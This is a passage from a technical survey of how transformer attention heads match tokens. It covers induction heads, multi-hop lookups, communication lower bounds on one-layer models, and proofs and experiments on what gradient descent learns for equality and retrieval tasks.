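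When A occurs several times, the head must also slightly favor later positions to pick out the most recent occurrence. When A has not occurred before, Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads attend to the first token of the text and do nothing, so that token acts as a default key.

### Two conditions at once

Suppose each candidate token describes an object, with its color in one subspace and its shape in another. A head with $W_{QK} = c\,(P_1 + P_2)$, where $P_1$ and $P_2$ project onto the two subspaces, adds the two match scores. For the query "red circle", a red circle scores $2c$, a red square or a blue circle scores $c$, and a blue square scores 0.

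A half match, a key that matches only one of the two attributes, scores $c$ less than a full match, where $c$ is the score of one attribute. If $c$ is large enough, the softmax gives nearly all the attention to the full match, so the head computes an "and". With $c = 11.5$, the red circle gets 99% of the attention among 1,000 keys even if all the others are half matches. If the two attributes have different scales, the smaller scale determines the margin.

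Adding scores also takes fewer dimensions. With one-hot codes for 32 colors and 32 shapes, the head needs 64 dimensions, whereas a separate one-hot code for each color-shape combination would take 1,024.

But this "and" only ranks the candidates, so if the text contains no red circle, the attention is split among the half matches. A default key that scores between a half match and a full match prevents this, but it raises $c$ to about 16.1, based on the margins worked out earlier.

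TokenGT, a transformer for graphs that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the same sum as an "or". Its input has one token for every node and one for every edge. Each node $k$ has an identifier $p_k$, and these identifiers are orthonormal, meaning perpendicular and of length 1. A node's token carries its identifier twice, as $(p_k, p_k)$, while the token for the edge between $u$ and $v$ carries $(p_u, p_v)$. Their dot product is

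$$p_k \cdot p_u + p_k \cdot p_v,$$

which is 1 if the edge touches the node and 0 if it doesn't. A head that attends from a node with this score gives all of the node's edges equal weight. It also needs some way to tell nodes from edges, because a node's dot product with itself is 2. TokenGT adds a type identifier to each token for this purpose.

The query $(p_u, p_v)$ can find one particular edge. That edge scores 2, and edges that share only one endpoint in the same slot score 1, so the sum again works as an "and".

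### Matching a run of tokens

In the sequence "A B C … D B E … A B", the last B matches two earlier Bs, one followed by C and the other by E. Only the token before each B indicates that C is the right continuation. An attention head can use that token if each position stores its two previous tokens in separate subspaces.

In general, let one first-layer head for each $m$ from 1 to $k$ attend $m$ places back and write what it finds through its own matrix $S_m$, and let $S_0$ be the projection onto the current token's subspace. The second-layer head then uses

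$$W_{QK} = c \sum_{m=0}^{k-1} S_m\, S_{m+1}^T .$$

Each term compares the token $m$ places before the query with the token $m+1$ places before the key. The score is $c$ times the number of agreements, so C scores $2c$ in the example and E scores $c$. Elhage and colleagues found that some two-layer models develop a head that attends a little further back than the previous token, presumably to support such comparisons.

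The construction needs $k$ heads in the first layer. With fewer, one head has to write several tokens into the same subspace as a weighted average. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves, under an added assumption about the model, that two attention-only layers with one head each cannot match runs of four or more tokens, even when there are only two different tokens.

### Chains of lookups

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study chains like the one in `a=1; b=a; c=b; print(c)` through a task they call $k$-hop induction. In the string `baebcabebdea`, the most recent `a` before the final one is followed by `b`, which is the one-hop answer. The most recent `b` before that `b` is followed by `c`, which is the two-hop answer.

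A transformer can do much better than one extra layer per hop because it processes all positions in parallel. After the second layer, every position can hold the address of its own one-hop answer. In the third layer, each position attends to that address and copies the address stored there, which is two hops from where it started. The fourth layer repeats this and reaches four hops, and the fifth reaches eight. Every step is another match on position, since each address is a pointer.

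Sanford and colleagues prove that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops, with one head per layer and a width that doesn't grow with the length of the text. Six layers are therefore enough for 16 hops, where the obvious method would need 17. A one-layer model can instead write out intermediate answers as extra tokens, but Sanford and colleagues prove that it needs at least $k$ such tokens unless its number of heads, width or precision grows with the length of the text.

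### Why one layer is not enough for induction

In a single layer, the key and value at B depend only on B and its position. No earlier layer has recorded that A came before B, so the query at the last A has nothing to match at B's position.

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) turns this into a proof, using a known result about two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number $i$ from 1 to $k$. Alice sends Bob a single message, and he must then name her $i$-th bit. Since Alice doesn't know $i$, her message must contain at least $k$ bits.

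Suppose some one-layer transformer can do induction. Alice and Bob write a sequence in which each of Alice's bits follows a symbol chosen by Bob. Bob puts a question mark before bit $i$ and a zero before every other bit. They end the sequence with another question mark. The correct induction output there is the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

To compute this output, Bob needs only one average vector and one total weight from Alice for each head, because each head returns a weighted average. With $h$ heads of dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision, she can send these in about $hmp$ bits. Her message must contain at least $k$ bits, so $hmp$ has to grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. With two layers, each layer can use a single head of constant width, with precision that grows with the logarithm of the length.

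This bound is unconditional, but it is weak for texts of moderate length. A layer with 12 heads of 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers can pass on more than 12,000 bits, so the bound doesn't rule out such a layer until the text has at least tens of thousands of tokens. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) also points out that bounds of this kind trade heads against dimension and precision, so they don't show that a given number of heads must fail regardless of dimension and precision.

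A similar argument applies to two lookups in a row. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers the task of finding $f(g(x))$ when the text lists the values of $f$ and $g$. Its proof counts the bits that three people must exchange to find the answer when one knows $f$, another knows $g$ and the third knows $x$.

### Pairs and triples

Checking whether two tokens match on two attributes still compares only two tokens. The task is harder when the answer depends on three tokens at once.

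Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, compare two versions of a number task. Each of $N$ tokens is a whole number below $M$. In Match2, the model must report for every token $x_i$ whether some $x_j$ satisfies

$$x_i + x_j = 0 \pmod M.$$

In Match3 it must find two other numbers, with $x_i + x_{j_1} + x_{j_2} = 0 \pmod M$.

Match2 is an equality test because the right partner is the number equal to $-x_i$. Sanford and colleagues place the numbers on a circle and use the query weights to reverse the angle, so the match score is proportional to $\cos(2\pi(x_i + x_j)/M)$ and peaks when the sum is zero. One head with three dimensions is enough, including for the blank token used when there is no match. As with the circle code in general, the gap between the scores of a match and the closest non-match becomes tiny when $M$ is large.

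For Match3, whether $x_{j_1}$ is useful depends on whether the text also contains the number that completes the triple, and the dot product of $x_i$ with $x_{j_1}$ doesn't include that information. The proof again uses Alice and Bob, who now hold one string of bits each and want to know whether both have a 1 at the same place. This is the set disjointness problem, which in the worst case takes as many bits of communication as the strings are long. Alice and Bob can translate their strings into numbers so that a zero-sum triple exists exactly when they share a 1. If one attention layer could compute Match3, they could use it to get the answer by exchanging roughly $mpH$ bits, where $H$ is the number of heads, so $mpH$ must grow almost in proportion to $N$.

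Sanford and colleagues only conjecture that Match3 stays hard with more layers. The restricted version they use in their one-layer proof becomes easy with two layers. So does a version in which the two partners are neighbors, because the first layer can add each number to the next one and the second can run Match2 on the sums. They expect language to be mostly easy in similar ways. A model can connect a subject, verb and object because the words are usually close together, or because it can join two of them first and then add the third.

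An attention layer that scores triples directly can compute Match3, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the text's length instead of the square. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) trained three kinds of small model, each with about 1,000 parameters, on sequences of 16 numbers below 64. Standard attention still did worse than the two cubic methods as data and depth increased. This fits the theory, but with only 16 tokens, the gap could as easily come from training as from a limit on what the layers can compute.

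### How many layers a chain needs

The doubling method follows $k$ hops in about $\log_2 k$ layers. The best-known answer to whether a much shallower model could do the same depends on a conjecture.

In their paper on logarithmic depth, Sanford and colleagues compare a transformer to *massively parallel computation*, a model of large computer clusters in which many machines each store a small part of the input. In every round, the machines compute on what they have and then exchange a limited number of messages. Sanford and colleagues prove that such a cluster can simulate an $L$-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to $L$, provided that the transformer's width times its number of heads stays well below the length of the text. So a very shallow transformer for a hard problem would give a very fast cluster algorithm for it.

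According to the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, telling whether a graph is one cycle of $n$ nodes or two separate cycles of $n/2$ takes at least on the order of $\log n$ rounds when each machine's memory is much smaller than the input. Walking around a cycle is a chain of lookups, and after $n/2$ steps the walk is back at its start if there are two cycles, or on the opposite side if there is only one. If the conjecture is true, $k$-hop induction needs a depth of order $\log k$ when $k$ grows as a power of the text's length, up to its square root, and the model's width is less than $k$.

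The conjecture still appears to be open in late 2026. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) treats it as open and gives an equivalent statement, that some problem solvable with logarithmic memory takes a cluster at least on the order of $\log n$ rounds. *Deterministic Distance Approximation in MPC via Improved Hitting Sets* (June 2026) also calls the bound a conjecture. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, October 2026) still lists the hardness of graph reachability in this model as depending on an unproved conjecture. Refuting the conjecture would remove the argument that logarithmic depth is necessary, but the doubling construction and the one-layer bounds don't depend on the conjecture.

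The Alice-and-Bob argument does not extend directly to deeper models, as *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) shows. For any division of the input between Alice and Bob, some small two-layer transformer can test whether their parts are identical. To test this themselves, they would have to exchange nearly everything they hold, so a short message can't in general reproduce the output of a two-layer transformer.

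*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) avoids relying on the conjecture by using a more elaborate communication argument. Its task is to apply a series of functions one after another, and its model passes information only from earlier text to later text. The proof goes through the layers one at a time, finding at each stage a large set of inputs that have different answers but that the messages so far cannot distinguish.

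### What a fixed-size memory has to hold

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a state of fixed size. If the question comes at the end, the state must already contain every answer the question might require. Suppose a text assigns each of 1,000 known names one of 1,024 values at random, then ends with a question about one name's value. The state needs about 10,000 bits, ten for each name. A transformer can leave each value at its own token and select the right one when the question arrives. It must keep a key vector and a value vector for every token, so it doesn't save memory, but its memory grows with the text while its weights stay the same size.

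Sanford and colleagues (2023) prove a bound of this type for a task in which each token carries a vector and a list of $q$ positions, and the model must return the average of the vectors at those positions. One attention head can do this approximately with a dimension that grows like $q \log N$, while a recurrent network needs a state of at least order $N$ bits. In a preliminary experiment, attention also learned the task from far fewer examples.

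The bound depends on the order of the text. When the question comes first, a recurrent network can discard everything irrelevant to it as it reads. With a larger state, the bound matters only for longer lists. A state of 100,000 16-bit numbers could in principle hold the values of 160,000 names. If a recurrent model with a state that size fails on a much shorter list, the reason must be how it uses the state.

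Sanford and colleagues prove that, to follow a chain of $k$ hops through $N$ tokens, a recurrent network needs either at least $k$ layers or a width of order $N/k^6$. This covers Mamba and other state-space models, which work as recurrent networks when they generate text. The width bound weakens quickly as $k$ grows, and is only about 6 for 100,000 tokens and five hops. A similar bound applies to forms of attention that reduce computation by replacing the softmax with a product of simple features, because they compress all the keys and values into one matrix of fixed size.

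### What an existence proof leaves open

Altabaa and colleagues derived predictions from seven theories of transformers and tested them on trained models. Predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that a task is easy. Predictions of easiness tend to rest on hand-built constructions that training may not produce.

In their main test of learning, they trained a four-layer transformer separately on each task, with up to 65,536 examples and inputs of up to 256 items. The model learned one-hop induction. In a separate test across several model sizes and position encodings, some models trained on inputs of at most 32 items also solved it on inputs of 256. The models failed at two-hop and three-hop induction in both tests, although four layers are enough for up to seven hops.

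Sanford and colleagues got a much better result in 2024. They trained models with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet, and the number of hops a model could learn roughly doubled with each added layer. The six-layer model handled all chains of up to 16 hops, and its attention patterns resembled the steps of the doubling construction. But each model trained on a mixture of chains from zero to 16 hops, so the short chains may have helped it learn the long ones. Altabaa and colleagues' models had to learn each chain length separately.

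One of the seven theories, C-RASP, wrongly predicts that even one hop is hard, because it allows attention only to average over earlier tokens with equal weights. Altabaa and colleagues prove that, for a family of retrieval tasks with a size parameter $m$, one softmax head needs a width proportional to $m$, while a transformer restricted to equal attention weights needs a width that grows almost as fast as $2^m$.

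Another of their tasks is to decide whether a listed graph contains a given edge. The two-condition match can do this in theory, but the small transformers did not learn it at the larger sizes. At least one of five pretrained language models solved it with 128 items and reasoning turned off, yet none of the five solved one-hop induction at that size. The prompts described each task in words and gave three worked examples, so these models had to infer which lookup to perform as well as perform it.

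## What gradient descent is proved to learn

The constructions so far use hand-picked weights. Proving what training learns requires showing where gradient descent leads from random or zero weights, and existing proofs do this only for simplified networks. For matching, the main question is whether training produces a query-key matrix that can compare any two identifiers or only tokens that appear in the training data.

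### Two matrices that fit the same data

Suppose the training data contains $N$ tokens, and their embeddings $e(1), \dots, e(N)$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Both of these query-key matrices give a score of $c$ to two copies of the same token and 0 to two different tokens:

$$W_{\text{table}} = c\sum_{k=1}^{N} e(k)\,e(k)^T, \qquad W_{\text{id}} = c\,P .$$

The first is a lookup table with one term for each known token. A term adds to the score only when the query and the key both contain that token's embedding. The second is an identity component, where $P$ projects onto the whole identifier subspace. The two matrices give the same scores on every training example, but they differ on a new token whose embedding is perpendicular to all the known ones. The lookup table gives such a token a score of 0 against itself, while the identity component gives it $c$.

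How much this matters depends on the embeddings. If the known embeddings fill the identifier subspace, the sum equals $P$ and the two matrices are the same. Random embeddings are an intermediate case. With 65 known tokens in 128 dimensions, a table scores a known token against itself at about $1.5c$ and a new token against itself at about $0.5c$, because the new vector overlaps a little with each known one. With many more tokens than dimensions, the table is close to a multiple of the identity.

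Gradient descent naturally builds a table, because the derivative of the match score $x^T W y$ with respect to $W$ is the outer product $x y^T$, so every update adds a weighted sum of outer products of vectors from the training data. If $W$ starts at zero and the embeddings stay fixed, a query perpendicular to every training vector scores zero against every key, however long training lasts. Boix-Adserà and colleagues use much the same reasoning for the value-output path. They prove that in the limit of a large embedding dimension, the earliest stage of training doesn't improve an attention layer's ability to copy a token absent from the training data.

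Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, describe the weight matrices of a small transformer as tables of this kind. For the second layer of an induction head, their matrix is

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k \in Q} e(k)\,\big(S\,e(k)\big)^T = \Big(\sum_{k \in Q} e(k)\,e(k)^T\Big)\, S^T ,$$

where $S$ is the matrix through which the previous-token head writes, and $Q$ is the set of tokens in the table. With $P$ in place of the sum, the head would work for every token.

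In their experiments, the contents of $Q$ depended on the training data. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of characters with the letter statistics of Shakespeare, each containing a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, the same character always followed a given trigger, but they chose that character anew for each sequence, so the model had to look back to predict it. The induction head responded mainly to the trigger characters when all sequences shared the same ones, and to any repeated character when the triggers varied. From a trigger's second appearance on, the two-layer model predicted the next character with over 99% accuracy with fixed triggers and 95% with varying ones, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model.

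The head that responds to any repeated character may have an identity component or just a table with 65 entries. Both would behave the same way, because the vocabulary had only 65 characters and any of them could be a trigger.

### How the table forms

Bietti and colleagues also prove that three gradient steps can build this induction head in a simplified model. The embeddings and most of the value-output weights are random and frozen, and the query weights are fixed at the identity. Each step updates one matrix, using the exact average gradient over the data distribution.

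The first step trains the output matrix of the second layer. Attention is still nearly uniform, so the head returns an average over the whole text. When a trigger appears again, that average always includes the right answer, while other characters appear in it no more often than usual. This weak signal trains the output matrix to predict whichever character the head attends to. Attending to the right answer now lowers the loss, so the second step writes the table into the second layer's query-key matrix. The third step makes the first-layer head attend to the previous token.

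Ordinary training of the simplified model follows a similar order. When the researchers froze the output matrix for the first 300 steps, training the query-key matrices during those steps achieved nothing. But the output matrix learned its associations even while the query-key matrices stayed at their random starting values. So a head apparently starts to match only once the model can use what the match retrieves.

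### Telling AA from AB with new symbols

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn to label strings made entirely of symbols absent from its training data, even though a table can't match a symbol it has no entry for. They call these problems template tasks. A template is a string with wildcards, such as `pp` or `pq`, and each example replaces the wildcards with actual symbols. Different wildcards get different symbols, and no wildcard can become a symbol that the template already contains. Each template has a label. In the same/different task, `pp` has label +1 and `pq` has label −1. The training data might contain `AA`, `BB` and `AB`, and the test might consist of `CC` and `CD`.

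A fully connected network, which has no attention, fails this test. It receives the string as one long vector with a separate input for every symbol at every position. If the training data never contains C or D, their inputs are always zero during training. The weights on those inputs start out random, and nothing in the data makes C's differ systematically from D's. Swapping C's and D's weights at only the second position therefore leaves the probability distribution of the trained weights unchanged.

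But this exchange turns `CC` into `CD`, so the network's output, averaged over random starting weights, must be the same value $a$ for both strings. Its expected squared error is at least $(1-a)^2$ on one string and $(-1-a)^2$ on the other, and one of these is at least 1. A network that always outputs 0 does just as well. More training data doesn't help, and the proof also covers Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent.

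The failure has more to do with the input format than with the lack of attention. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, gave fully connected networks a fixed random vector for each symbol, the same at both positions, and these networks did learn to compare new symbols. They also give a solution with only four hidden units. If $s$ and $s'$ are the sums of the coordinates of the two symbol vectors, the network computes

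$$|s + s'| - r\,|s - s'| .$$

For equal symbols, the second term is zero and the output is positive. For different symbols, the output is negative with probability $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan r$, which is about 94% for $r = 10$.

The number of training symbols such a network needs depends on how much its internal features change during training. A few symbols are enough when the features change a lot, whatever the dimension of the vectors, but when they barely change, Tong and Pehlevan prove that the number needed grows no faster than the square of the dimension.

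A transformer also uses the same embedding for a symbol at every position, so exchanging C and D at only one position is no longer a symmetry of the network. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the one-hot codes of the tokens in a string. The matrix $XX^T$ has a 1 wherever two positions hold the same token and a 0 everywhere else:

$$\texttt{AA}: \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \texttt{AB}: \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

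The two letters match in `AA` and `CC` but not in `AB` or `CD`. Even an untrained head's output depends on whether they match. Suppose the head attends equally to the two letters and an end marker, and different tokens have perpendicular unit vectors as their values. The output then has a squared length of 5/9 for `AA`, because the two equal values add up, and 3/9 for `AB`.

The proof uses a network of infinite width. Training its last layer then amounts to predicting a label from the labels of similar training strings, where a fixed function $K$ measures similarity. If the data is varied enough, most pairs of strings share no symbols, and their similarity depends only on their templates:

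$$T = \begin{pmatrix} K(\texttt{AA}, \texttt{BB}) & K(\texttt{AA}, \texttt{BC}) \\ K(\texttt{BC}, \texttt{AA}) & K(\texttt{AB}, \texttt{CD}) \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $T$ is invertible, strings from different templates have different patterns of similarity to the rest of the data, and a new string gets roughly the average label of its template. For a fully connected network with one-hot inputs, similarity depends only on the number of positions where two strings agree. That number is zero in all four cases, so all entries of $T$ are equal and $T$ is not invertible. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that the transformer's $T$ is invertible for almost every choice of the constants that scale attention and position.

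### The error bound and what it leaves untrained

For a string $x$ that matches the template $z$, the theorem bounds the difference between the prediction $\hat f(x)$ and the correct label $f_*(z)$:

$$|\hat f(x) - f_*(z)| \le B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{n}} + B\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and the bound fails with probability at most $\eta$ plus a term that shrinks exponentially with $n$. The data diversity $\rho$ is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol replaces a wildcard in a template. If the template `pq` uses 100 names equally often, each name appears in one string out of 50, so $\rho = 50$. More examples with the same 100 names reduce only the first term of the bound, and halving the second term takes four times as many names.

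The bound doesn't determine how much data is enough, because the constant $B$ depends on the task and on the inverse of $T$. $B$ may be large, because starting weights that make attention nearly even probably give a $T$ that is only just invertible. With perfectly even attention, as in the example with 5/9 and 3/9, $T$ still has no inverse. The proof that $T$ usually has an inverse needs a series expansion of the attention function up to tenth-order derivatives.

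In the proof, gradient descent trains only the last layer, so the network labels new symbols correctly without learning to match them. Correct answers on new symbols therefore do not prove that a model's query-key matrix has an identity component.

In one experiment, training only the last layer was enough for the transformer to generalise to new symbols, but it took more examples and more passes through them than training all the weights. Making the initial attention weights 8 or 64 times larger helped. Boix-Adserà and colleagues conjecture that sharper attention gives more weight to the features that reflect coincidences between tokens. Their proof led them to suggest adding a trainable multiple of the identity matrix to every query-key matrix.

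### Which matrices the symmetries of the data allow

Musat and colleagues prove a result about the query-key matrices. In their tasks, a model is given short blocks of tokens and predicts the next token. For example, the answer for `[a b] [c d] [a]` is `b`. The common tokens also have fixed partners, as "salt" has "pepper". Renaming the common tokens leaves the data distribution unchanged as long as partners remain partners. Shifting the positions also leaves it unchanged, because each block starts at a random position.

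If a renaming doesn't affect the weights either, it can't affect the average gradient. Let $G_{ab}$ be the entry of the gradient that changes the score between tokens $a$ and $b$. Some renaming turns any common token into any other, so all the entries $G_{aa}$ must be equal. By the same argument, all the entries for a token and its partner must be equal, and so must all the remaining entries. For 16 tokens, this reduces 256 numbers to three:

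$$G = g_1 P + g_2\, C + g_3\, \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T .$$

The matrix $C$ maps each token to its partner, and every entry of $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$ is 1. Musat and colleagues eliminate the $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$ term by assuming that the embeddings average to zero.

Similarly few matrices are possible for positions. They are the identity on the position subspace, $P_{\text{pos}}$, which compares a position with itself, and the shift $M$, which compares a position with the one before it, along with the powers of $M$. No term compares a token with a position, because a suitable shift reverses the sign of every position vector and leaves the tokens unchanged.

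In later layers, each of these matrices can also act on the outputs of earlier heads. Weights that start in the span of the resulting matrices stay there throughout training. Musat and colleagues call this span the Invariant Manifold of Inductive Reasoning.

For weights that start in the span, the theorem rules out a table that covers only some of the common tokens. This is because all the common tokens play the same role in the data, not because gradient descent has a bias toward general rules. A table with equal entries for all the common tokens is the same matrix as the identity component. The fixed triggers used by Bietti and colleagues break this symmetry, and with them the head worked for only some characters.

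Musat and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, in which partners form ordered pairs, such as a first name and a surname. The renamings can no longer swap first names with surnames, so the identity component splits into separate matrices for first names, surnames and all other tokens, and each can grow at its own rate. If every token had its own statistics, every token would have its own coefficient, as in a general lookup table.

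The data also contains rare tokens, which get a new embedding in every sequence, so the model can't memorise them. Their embeddings have the same mean and average outer product as those of the common tokens. They therefore lie in the same subspace, where $P$ can compare them too. This lets the identity component match tokens whose embeddings are new.

### Four coordinates out of 28

The simplest case is a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and blocks of two tokens. The first layer's query-key matrix has four coordinates, one each for $P$, $C$, $P_{\text{pos}}$ and $M$. In the second layer, the query and the key can each use either the original embedding or the first head's output. That gives four combinations for each of the four matrices, or 16 coordinates. The output layer can predict a token or its partner, and can read it from four places in the residual stream, which adds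 eight coordinates for a total of 28.

Musat and colleagues trained such a model for 250 steps on sequences with four pairs and a query. The vocabulary had 16 common and 64 rare tokens, and 90% of the tokens in a sequence were rare. Only four coordinates grew appreciably. In the table, $S$ and $V$ are the value-output paths of the first and second heads, and $S^+$ and $V^+$ are the pseudo-inverses that undo them.

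| Coordinate | Matrix | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | $M$, first layer | attends to the previous token |
| $\beta$ | $P S^+$, second layer | compares the query token with the previous token stored at each position |
| $\gamma$ | $P V^+$, output | predicts the token that the second head fetched |
| $\delta$ | $C$, output | predicts the usual partner of the query token |

The coordinate $\beta$ controls the equality test. It scales the same query-key matrix as in the hand-built induction head, so the match score is $\beta$ where the stored token equals the query token and 0 where it differs. The coordinates $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ make up an induction head. The last coordinate, $\delta$, represents a memorised association that ignores the context.

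The researchers tested these roles by deleting parts of the trained model. With only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ left, it correctly completed 75% of rare-token pairs, compared with 77% for the whole model. With only $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, accuracy on these pairs fell to 5%. With only $\delta$, accuracy was 1% on rare-token pairs but 99% on memorised partners.

In another run, they removed everything except these four coordinates after every training step. The model learned at nearly the same pace, so four numbers seem to describe most of the change in about 50,000 weights. The reported details of this comparison are from a single random seed.

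### Which data teaches a model to match

In this model, $\delta$ grew well before the other three coordinates. $\delta$ alone is enough to answer every query whose answer is the usual partner, while the induction head needs $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together. Once $\delta$ is large, the usual-partner queries produce almost no loss, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient of the other three.

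Let $f_r$ be the share of queries with a rare token. Among the other queries, let $f_v$ be the share whose answer in this text is not the usual partner. Musat and colleagues prove that the memorised association multiplies the gradient for the induction head by

$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\, f_v ,$$

in the limit of a large vocabulary and a fully learned association. If 10% of queries have a rare token and 20% of the rest have an unusual answer, the factor is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$. If only the size of the gradient mattered, the model would take about 3.6 times as long to learn to match. With no rare tokens and no unusual answers, the factor is zero, and memorisation removes the incentive to match.

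This proof also assumes that the query token's usual partner doesn't appear among the unrelated pairs in the text. The researchers' own data sometimes breaks this assumption. They estimate that the resulting error is on the order of $n(1 - f_r)/N_c$, for $n$ pairs, $N_c$ common tokens and a fraction $f_r$ of rare tokens. With four pairs, 16 common tokens and 90% rare tokens, as in the experiment, that is about 0.03. With 10% rare tokens it would be about 0.23, almost as large as the factor of 0.28. The proved formula is therefore more accurate for large vocabularies than for small ones.

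Repetition makes matching easier to learn. If the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in a long list, the gradient for the induction head is about $b$ times as large, because each copy adds the same signal while the contributions of unrelated pairs cancel on average. The relative error is of order $b/n$, so the result is of little use for a list of only four pairs.

Bietti and colleagues found that their model learned to use the context more slowly when the data had fewer triggers, when the fixed triggers were all rare characters, and when the triggers varied between sequences. They suspect that varying triggers slow learning because the table needs more entries.

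Rare triggers slow learning down, even though rare tokens speed it up in Musat and colleagues' formula. The reason is that $f_r$ measures how often the model gets a query that it can answer only by matching, and such queries seldom occur if the only triggers are rare characters. With varied triggers, the model takes longer to learn, but the head then works for every character.

The variety of answers in training matters too. Models trained with uniformly random answers also did well on answers that followed ordinary letter statistics, but models trained with answers that followed those statistics did worse on other answers.

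### Several circuits for the same task

The theorem doesn't determine which heads will do the matching. In a model with three layers and one head per layer, an induction head can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Let $\beta_{12}$, $\beta_{13}$ and $\beta_{23}$ be the equality tests of these three circuits. Musat and colleagues trained several thousand models with different starting values of $\beta_{12}$ and $\beta_{23}$, with all other coordinates starting at zero.

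A large $\beta_{23}$ tended to produce the circuit in layers 2 and 3. A larger $\beta_{12}$ seemed to help the circuit in layers 1 and 3, even though that circuit doesn't use it. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need large values of both. The researchers think the two circuits that start in layer 1 help each other because they share its previous-token head, whereas the circuit in layers 2 and 3 uses the same layers in different ways. A large $\beta_{23}$ may then hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which lets the one in layers 1 and 2 form. All three circuits make the same comparison, so the starting weights affect which layers make it but not the comparison itself.

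The coordinates can also help find circuits in a trained model. Musat and colleagues trained five-layer transformers on two-hop lookups. To make learning easier, they used the one-hop answer as the target half of the time. They then projected the weights onto the subspace and deleted coordinates one at a time, always choosing one whose removal did little harm, until any further deletion would raise the loss above a set limit.

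This method recovered two circuits. Both used the coordinates that the lookups required, plus a few others that slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. A search that only identifies important heads would miss these extra coordinates. The theorem covers only plain gradient descent, but the training run used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the method's success is experimental evidence and does not follow from the proof.

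### The assumptions behind the invariant subspace

Musat and colleagues assume that the common tokens' embeddings are perpendicular, equally long and centred on zero. This is impossible, because perpendicular vectors of equal length can't sum to zero. The nearest arrangement for 16 unit vectors gives every pair a dot product of −1/15. The error looks repairable, since the symmetry argument should still work with that arrangement. It mainly requires each renaming to act as a rotation.

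The required width is a more serious problem. Each head must write to its own subspace, perpendicular to everything already in the residual stream, so a layer with $H$ heads multiplies the required width by $H + 1$. The experiments used widths of 128, 256 and 1,024 for two, three and five layers with one head each. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads would need a residual stream about 23 trillion times as wide as its embeddings. Real models have to let these subspaces overlap, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

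The theorem also treats the query-key matrix as a single matrix that training adjusts directly. In an ordinary head, training adjusts $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately, and the gradient of each depends on the other, so their product follows a different path. A head with fewer dimensions than the identifier subspace also can't represent the whole identity component, so it can compare tokens along only some of that subspace's directions.

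The assumption that value-output paths are fixed matters especially for $\beta$, because the equality test has to undo how the first head's value-output path transforms the identifier. In a real model, that path keeps changing while the second head learns to read its output. Musat and colleagues sketch how the proof might extend to trainable value weights and separate query and key weights, but they leave a complete proof to future work. Bietti and colleagues' three-step theorem also assumes that the first layer's value weights are frozen.

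An appendix extends the invariant-subspace theorem to feedforward layers, but one step looks wrong. It assumes that rotating the position vectors and applying a nonlinearity to each coordinate can be done in either order with the same result. The order matters for ReLU, the common nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero. Rotating $(1, 0)$ by half a turn and then applying ReLU gives $(0, 0)$, while applying ReLU first gives $(-1, 0)$.

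The theorem's biggest limitation is that it applies only to weights that start exactly in the subspace. Random weights almost never do, because the subspace has only 28 of about 50,000 dimensions. Musat and colleagues don't prove that training pulls nearby weights toward the subspace, so weights that start slightly outside it could move further away. Their two-layer model did move toward it during training, which suggests that the subspace is stable at least in that case.

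That model, however, was trained on tokens that were interchangeable by design. Words in ordinary text differ in how often they appear and which words they appear with, and any real training set is finite. The average gradient therefore lacks the symmetry that prevents a table from favouring some tokens over others.

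## What small trained models learn on lookup and relational tasks

Researchers can also train a small model from random weights and then examine what its heads compare. Attention patterns show which tokens a head selects, but not what information led to the selection. The query-key weights show which pairs of vectors would score highly. An intervention, which changes a vector while the model runs, shows whether the result depends on what that vector encodes.

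### Two hidden codes and one head

Lee and colleagues used weights and interventions to study the task described earlier, in which each candidate embeds two hidden codes through the matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$, and the query embeds one candidate's codes through $B_1$ and $B_2$. All embeddings have 32 dimensions. Each code is a string of 1s and −1s in the binary version and of Gaussian random numbers in the continuous version. The 8-dimensional heads had to match codes of 2 to 6 numbers each, and the 16-dimensional heads had to match codes of 4 to 12.

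The exception to the 99% accuracy was the continuous codes in 8-dimensional heads, where it dropped to about 85%. The short codes may explain this better than the small heads do. Short Gaussian vectors vary a lot in length, and a long wrong key can outscore the right one. With two numbers in each code, a head that compared all four by a plain dot product would still give a wrong candidate the highest score about 44% of the time. (The shortest binary codes raise a different problem. Two codes of two bits have only 16 combinations, so among 16 independently drawn candidates the right one would have a double about 62% of the time. The sampling presumably excluded doubles, since no head could otherwise reach 99%.)

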